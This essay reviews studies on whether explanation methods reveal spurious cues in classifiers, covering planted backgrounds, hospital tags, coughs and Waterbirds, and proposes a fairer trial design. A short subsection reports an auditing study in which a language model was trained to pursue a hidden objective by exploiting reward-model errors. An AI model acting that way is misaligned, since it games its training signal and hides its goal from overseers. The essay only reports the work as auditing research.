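Suppose wolves and huskies are equally common in the photos people will submit, but snow is three times as common behind wolves as behind huskies. If the animal is only a grey blur against snow, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of a wolf, and a good classifier should label it "wolf". If the animal's face is clear and favours a husky by 1,000 to 1, the snow should reduce those odds to about 333 to 1, and the label should still be "husky". A classifier goes wrong when it gives the snow more weight than that, for instance because every wolf in its training photos stood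 in snow.

How much weight a classifier should give the background therefore depends on where people will use it. Gwern mentions a skin cancer classifier that reportedly treated a ruler in the photo as a sign of malignancy, because dermatologists tend to measure the growths that worry them. The ruler is informative in clinics where they keep doing so, but photos that patients take at home would have no ruler, and the classifier might then underestimate the risk of a dangerous growth.

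Even a cue that is reliable everywhere can be useless in practice. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A classifier that detects the tube could score well at every hospital but would miss patients who have not yet been treated. Swapping backgrounds or testing at another hospital would not reveal this problem, so evaluators also need to consider how the predictions will be used.

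### What would settle the question

To find out how common the problem is, researchers would need to sample classifiers at random from those in use, instead of starting with known failures or notorious datasets. They would also have to decide in advance how much reliance on backgrounds counts as a fault, and then test each classifier with altered backgrounds and on data from a new source.

A small sample would be enough to distinguish the two possibilities in the earlier example, that 30 percent of classifiers have the fault or that only 3 percent do. Among 30 randomly chosen classifiers, one would expect about nine faulty ones in the first case and about one in the second. A researcher who called the fault common if four or more had it, and rare otherwise, would be wrong about 1 percent of the time in either case. Detecting a smaller difference would require a larger sample.

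Getting access to models is harder. Sarridis and colleagues included 194 public models but had to leave out proprietary ones. Researchers also need to know which cues to test. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes an attempt to find unexpected associations in vision-language models without choosing a task first, which could reveal cues that nobody thought to vary.

Measuring how serious the problem is would require different data: how many wrong decisions a deployed system made because of the cue, what consequences they had, and how long it took someone to notice. For the pneumonia classifier, that would mean following patients at a new hospital and comparing the classifier's output with their eventual diagnoses.

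## Do explanations reveal a fault that nobody has pointed out?

Explanations can help people confirm a fault they already suspect, as long as it is easy to see. There is much less evidence that explanations help people find a fault nobody has mentioned, which is what Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to test with the snow classifier. Later researchers have planted other faults, and the two most directly relevant studies gave weaker results than the 27-person test.

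### What a planted fault can test

Researchers who plant a fault can check that the model really has it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, do this by adding the misleading cue to pictures and counting how often the label changes. Let $f(x)$ be the label for a picture $x$, let $x^{+c}$ be the same picture with the cue added, and let $j$ be the label that went with the cue in training. Their score is

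$$S = P\bigl(f(x^{+c}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr).$$

For the snow classifier, $S$ would be the share of photos classified as "husky" that switch to "wolf" when someone edits snow into them. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty if $S$ was above 0.85 and as sound if $S$ was below 0.1 for every cue and every label. This gave them sound networks to compare with the faulty ones.

The design's weakness is that researchers tend to plant cues that are easy to add, such as a text label, a stripe or a new background. People can see and name these cues, but they may have no name for an unplanned one, such as the traces that reveal which hospital took an X-ray.

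The researchers also chose which pictures the 27 subjects saw. The subjects did not know about the snow, but half of their ten photos contained it. An engineer who doesn't know about a fault might happen to look only at pictures without the cue, and the fault could then stay hidden because LIME cannot highlight snow that isn't there.

### Dogs on borrowed backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. Given only the backgrounds, the network gave the matching label 97 percent of the time.

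They then applied 15 explanation methods, including LIME, that show how much each part of a picture contributed to the label. They compared each method's maps with an ideal map that marked the whole background and none of the animal. Their similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. LIME scored 0.59, and 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. On a more lenient comparison, all 15 scored at least 0.78. The researchers concluded that these methods can identify a misleading background.

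To test whether people would act on such maps, they recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list. More than 80 percent reported some experience with machine learning. Each participant played a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether a model was ready for customers. The models sorted dogs into ten breeds. The faulty one was trained on photos in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

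The participants saw photos, the model's labels and maps from three of the methods (LIME was not one of them). These were the average ratings:

| Explanation method | Sound model | Model trained on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Gradient maps show how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the picture. Participants rated the faulty model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the sound one with these two methods, but slightly higher with Integrated Gradients, which adds up sensitivities as the picture fades in from black.

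Adebayo and colleagues stress that participants did not convincingly reject the faulty model. Most said that its maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended it.

Participants rejected a model trained on random labels much more firmly, mainly because its predicted labels were visibly wrong. A model that has learned backgrounds doesn't make such visible errors when the backgrounds match the ones it learned, as they did in the photos that participants saw.

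The gap in the first two rows may not be entirely due to the maps. Someone who sees beagle after beagle in front of a canyon could become suspicious without any explanation. The study had no group that saw only the photos and labels, so it can't separate the two effects.

### Users with and without a warning

The 2022 study added that missing group and addressed a conflict in the earlier evidence. Adebayo and colleagues cite the snow classifier as one of several demonstrations that explanations can expose misleading cues, but other studies had found that users struggle to find such cues with explanations. Adebayo's team suspected that explanations work mainly when somebody already knows what to look for.

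They planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue went with a single label, in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees or photos of ten dog breeds. They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Maps of the picture**, made with four methods, among them SmoothGrad.
- **Concept tests**, using a method called TCAV. The user collects example pictures of a concept, such as "hospital tag", and TCAV measures how strongly the network's score for a label responds to it.
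- **Influential training examples**, a ranking of the training pictures that did most to shape a prediction.

The following similarity scores are for SmoothGrad on dog photos; this study did not include LIME. The researchers describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and scores above 0.75 as high similarity.

| Maps compared | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on pictures with the cue, and an ideal map marking only the cue | 0.76 | 0.30 |
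| Faulty and sound networks, both on pictures with the cue | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Faulty and sound networks, both on ordinary pictures | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The maps revealed the tag but not the blur. They were also prone to false alarms. When the researchers gave the fault-free network a picture with the tag, its map had a similarity of 0.73 to the ideal map, almost as high as the faulty network's 0.76. A user who saw the tag highlighted could hardly have told whether the network relied on it.

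The last row covers the user who sees no picture with the cue. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert this user to the tag. But the score of 0.41 is close to weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps did differ. Two networks without the fault might differ as much, and the score is hard to interpret without that comparison.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name. When they tested only for ordinary concepts, such as the bones of the hand, the results gave no sign of a fault. An automatic alternative uses segments of the pictures as concepts, but it isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

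The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, again on a scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. A random half of the design warned participants explicitly about possible misleading cues, and the other half did not. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
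|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method worked for people who had not been warned, and that only TCAV worked for people who had, because the median fell below the midpoint only in that case. Their conclusion is right if the test is whether people reject the faulty model.

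The table also contains some evidence that explanations help. Without a warning, people who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, while all three groups with explanations gave it a 3, a difference the researchers mark as statistically significant. SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated the faulty model one point below the sound one whether or not they had a warning. So these two kinds of explanation seem to have made people who had no warning less confident in a bad model, though not enough to reject it. The influential examples lowered the rating of the sound model as well, which suggests that they only made people more cautious. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, however, so the actual effects could be larger or smaller.

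Several things helped 25 of Ribeiro's 27 subjects notice the snow. They had taken courses that covered this kind of fault, whereas about a quarter of the 200 had no familiarity with machine learning. Snow also fills a large part of a photo, and the subjects had seen a husky in snow classified as a wolf. Perhaps most importantly, Ribeiro and colleagues asked how the algorithm distinguished the two animals, which prompts people to look for a rule. Someone who only has to decide whether to recommend a model may never ask that question.

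### Information that people cannot see

An explanation may contain evidence of a fault that people fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human user with a program. For each of three planted cues (a small square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple pictures of shapes. The program learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each type, then classified explanations from the remaining 60 networks as faulty or sound, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

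The program was right in 72 to 83 percent of cases with maps of the picture, depending on the cue, and in 80 to 89 percent with influential training examples. It could often detect the fault even from pictures without the cue, if they showed the shape that had appeared with the cue in training. With maps of those pictures, it was right in 84 to 90 percent of cases.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores of the 2022 study. On their own pictures, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the comparison with the ideal map, where a perfect method scored 1. A reader of these scores would not realise that one of the methods was worthless. (Adebayo and colleagues had found that random images score close to 0, so the problem probably depends on the pictures and the maps.)

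The result shows that the explanations contain usable information, but not that a program could find an unknown fault. This program learned from 70 networks with the same fault it was meant to detect, so a developer would already have to know about the fault to supply those examples.

### Coughs, waterbirds and watermarks

Recent studies have planted faults in other kinds of data and tried to automate the search for them. They still don't show whether a person who hasn't been told about a fault would find it.

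In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise emotions in recorded speech and added coughs to the "happy" recordings only. The network's area under the curve for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943. They then used a method related to LIME that silences short stretches of a recording and measures how the output changes. On average, it ranked a randomly chosen slice of cough above a randomly chosen slice of the rest of the recording 92 percent of the time.

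They inferred that if nobody had known about the coughs, "these explanations would effectively expose the problem." This may be true, since a cough is easy to hear and name. But they didn't test this on listeners, and they calculated the 92 percent from the known positions of the coughs. In their printed example, the explanation for a network trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance, so a listener might have wrongly suspected that network too.

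The method in *SPELUNKA* produces words instead of maps, which could help with cues that people overlook. It asks a vision-language model for the pictures that best match a word such as "person", and has another program write captions for all the pictures. It then compares how often each thing appears in the captions of the best matches and in the captions overall. The captioning program makes mistakes, but the researchers show that these need not reverse the result. If it mentions a thing in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, the expected difference is

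$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}},$$

which has the right sign whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. The formula also shows what the method would miss. Captions are unlikely to mention faint resizing marks, so both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would be zero and the association would disappear.

The researchers checked their method on Waterbirds, a dataset whose training pictures pair each type of bird with a matching background, and it extracted words such as "water", "ocean" and "trees". This is weak evidence, because the background bias in Waterbirds was already well known, and those words would come up often in captions whether or not a model relied on them. Better evidence comes from a collection of faces, in which the researchers found 15 associations that nobody had planted. Of these, 14 had the same direction in a second collection.

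Delzer and Bender's 2026 reproducibility study tests such a search under harder conditions. In most of their datasets, a cue matched the label in 98 percent of the pictures of at least one class, and only eight training pictures in each rare group went against the pattern. One network, trained to detect cancer in tissue samples from two hospitals, scored 99 percent on validation pictures with the same bias as the training set, but 55 percent on a balanced test.

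Delzer and Bender searched for the planted cues with SpRAy, a tool that makes a map for every picture and groups similar maps together. A group of maps that all highlight a watermark, for example, would suggest that the network relies on it. SpRAy gave usable groups for five of the nine dataset versions. It was accurate only for the simplest cue, the brightness of a plain background, and it failed completely when the cue was a person's gender. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they had to inspect plots and draw the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have repeated their successes.

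SpRAy also found two cues that Delzer and Bender had not planted. Some tissue pictures from one hospital had a black bar across them, and all of those in the sample had the same label. In a task about blond hair, the tool grouped photos by background colour. These are the best examples here of an explanation tool pointing to something unexpected, but Delzer and Bender had no labels for these cues and did not check how much the networks relied on them.

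They also compared five ways of repairing the networks. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which had the highest average accuracy across the groups in six of nine cases. It edits each picture just enough to change the network's label, and an expert then judges whether the picture really belongs to the new class. An expert who sees a frowning face with a bolder watermark can answer "no" without having suspected the watermark. In the study, however, a network trained on unbiased data took the expert's place. Bender is also one of the method's inventors. The method brought no improvement on one version of the tissue data.

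### Hidden objectives in language models

Researchers now plant faults in language models too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. They first taught it about supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that the training had not rewarded.

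Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. Those three examined the model's internal features, probed its behaviour and searched its training data. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals or training data and could only send it questions.

This exercise was closer to a search for an unknown fault than the image studies were. It doesn't show how much explanations contributed, since the successful teams also had the training data. All the teams examined the same faulty model, so the exercise could not measure how often they would have reported a fault in a sound one.

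### Ruling out methods cheaply

Defenders of planted faults can reply that an easy test can still rule out methods. If a method can't expose a fault that is large, visible and under the researchers' control, there is little reason to try it on a subtle one in a hospital. Such a test may need only a few networks and no human subjects.

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the last layers. Guided Backpropagation and several related methods kept producing almost the same maps. A map that stays the same when those layers become random can't reveal a fault in them.

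The reply works only if the planted fault is easier to find than the real ones and the test is otherwise fair. SpRAy may have failed partly because the rare groups were so small, and it might do better with more data. Passing an easy test is also weak evidence that a method works on harder faults. LIME highlighted the sky and the bamboo well enough, but a developer can't conclude from this that it would reveal an unfamiliar cue to someone who wasn't looking for one.

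### A trial that would settle the matter

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current tests may not carry over to real situations, and proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models. A convincing trial could use such a collection, with four conditions:

- The users don't know which faults to expect, or whether a given model has one.
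- They judge a mixture of faulty and sound models.
- People who did not develop the explanation method choose the faults and the pictures. They include unplanned faults that someone has confirmed by other means.
- The researchers count both hits (faulty models that users flag) and false alarms (sound models that users flag).

One group of users would see explanations, another only the pictures and labels, and a third explanations with randomly chosen highlights. Counting only the faulty models that users flag could be misleading. Suppose users with explanations flag 80 percent of the faulty models and 60 percent of the sound ones, while users without them flag 50 and 20 percent. Users with explanations catch more faulty models, but the gap between the two rates shrinks from 30 points to 20, so the explanations have made users more suspicious and worse at telling faulty models from sound ones.

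The value of a warning also depends on how common faults are. If users flag 80 percent of faulty models and 20 percent of sound ones, and 30 percent of all models are faulty, then 63 percent of their warnings are correct. If only 3 percent of models are faulty, 11 percent of their warnings are correct.

A few hundred people could be enough for the trial. If explanations raised the share of faults that people notice from 60 to 80 percent, about 82 people per group, each judging one faulty model, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. A similar number would have to judge sound models. The faults would also need to vary, because testing a thousand people on the same tag would reveal little about other cues.

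Users should also have to name the cue they suspect. The researchers could then add that cue to new pictures, or remove it, and see whether the label changes. This would confirm the planted faults that users find and test any suspicion that nobody had anticipated, such as one about the black bar in the tissue pictures.
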